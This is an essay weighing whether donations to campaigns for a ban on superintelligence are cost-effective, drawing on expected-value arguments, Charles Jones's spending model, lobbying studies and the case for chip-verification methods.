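Some published arguments leave out how much a donor can change the probability of a delay. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* gives AI a 50% chance of going well if superintelligence arrives by 2034 and 70% if people delay it to 2100. It values a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars and the cost of waiting at 1% of that, so waiting has a much higher expected value. With those values, an improvement of about half a percentage point would justify the 66-year delay, because nearly all the value lies in the distant future. A commenter objects that the calculation assumes civilisation will not collapse in the meantime. Even if every number is right, the essay compares the two futures as though somebody could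 choose between them, when a donor can only buy a slightly better chance of the delay.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones accounts for how much spending would reduce the risk. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones assumes that money could remove at most half of a 1% extinction risk, and that spending a year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, even ignoring future generations. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero. When Jones varied his inputs over ten million simulations, the best amount was also zero in a third of them. He studies safety spending in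 general, but the same reasoning applies to bans, since the same small risk can justify an enormous effort or none, depending on whether the effort works.

In the two-scenario model of a ban, raising the chance of joint alarm by one percentage point, from 25% to 26%, lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.017 percentage points. The forum post *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* collects what various people would pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Their answers are mostly near $1 billion, although one of them called his range off-the-cuff. At that price, the one-point increase in the chance of alarm is worth $1.7 billion. A $10 million campaign would break even if it raised that chance by 0.006 percentage points, or about one chance in 17,000.

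By Jones's valuation of a life, the same reduction is worth more than $500 billion to Americans alone. The two prices differ so much partly because donors have far less money than governments. One calculation in *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* implies paying half a billion dollars to postpone misaligned AI by a day. A participant in that discussion points out that donors could not afford many such days and would have to become choosier.

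One chance in 17,000 is a low threshold, but no campaign could ever show that it had met it, or that it had not changed the probability by the same amount in the wrong direction. One commenter on the donor's essay *Where I am donating in 2024* thinks PauseAI is probably doing more harm than good.

Research on lobbying offers some measurements, but only of whether policies become law. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (Kang, 2015) tracked 538 energy policies through the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points on average, partly because supporters and opponents cancelled each other out. An unopposed group lobbying alone would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Companies still earned back far more than they spent because the policies were worth so much to them, which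 is the best evidence that tiny changes in probability can be worth paying for.

However, a ban on superintelligence would face opposition, and opponents have the advantage. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a research review, concludes that lobbying against a proposal probably achieves more per dollar than lobbying for one, and that defenders of the status quo usually win. Its cost-effectiveness model assumes that lobbying raises a policy's chance of passing by zero to five percentage points and that one policy in ten does harm. But it recommends choosing policies without organised opposition, which excludes a ban on superintelligence. The closest measured case is probably the Waxman–Markey climate bill of 2009, which also threatened rich companies. The economist Ashwin Rode estimates that lobbying on both sides lowered the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 points. Big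 Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives a drop from 55% to 42%, and reports that companies expecting to lose lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain.

Supporters of campaigning answer that few people are doing it. PauseAI calls a social movement for AI safety badly neglected and says that funding its work is among the best uses of money for reducing AI risk, though as a group seeking funds it has a motive to say so. *Where I am donating in 2024*, written by a donor without that motive, also favors advocacy for a pause, on the grounds that alignment research may well not succeed in time. Its sequel, *Where I am donating in 2025*, suggests that the value of an extra dollar may fall in proportion to what others have already spent. If that holds here, a cause with a tenth of the funding and a tenth of the promise would be as good a use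 of the next dollar.

Alternatives to a ban also require many things to go right. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must hold for Google's 2025 safety plan to work, and calls that plan the best any leading company has published. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding and all were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be only 17%, though these conditions are surely linked. A donor who multiplies the probabilities of each step toward a ban, but judges technical research by its general promise, is holding the ban to a stricter standard.

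Better methods of checking what chips are doing would raise the chance of enforcement in futures where governments are jointly alarmed, which account for nearly all of a ban's value. They would also help with a verified slowdown. In the model, raising the chance of enforcement in alarmed futures from 60% to 70% adds 0.6 percentage points to the probability of success, about as much as raising the chance of joint alarm from 25% to 29%. Engineers can develop these methods without persuading legislators, and the methods would be useful even without a ban, which governments do not yet want.
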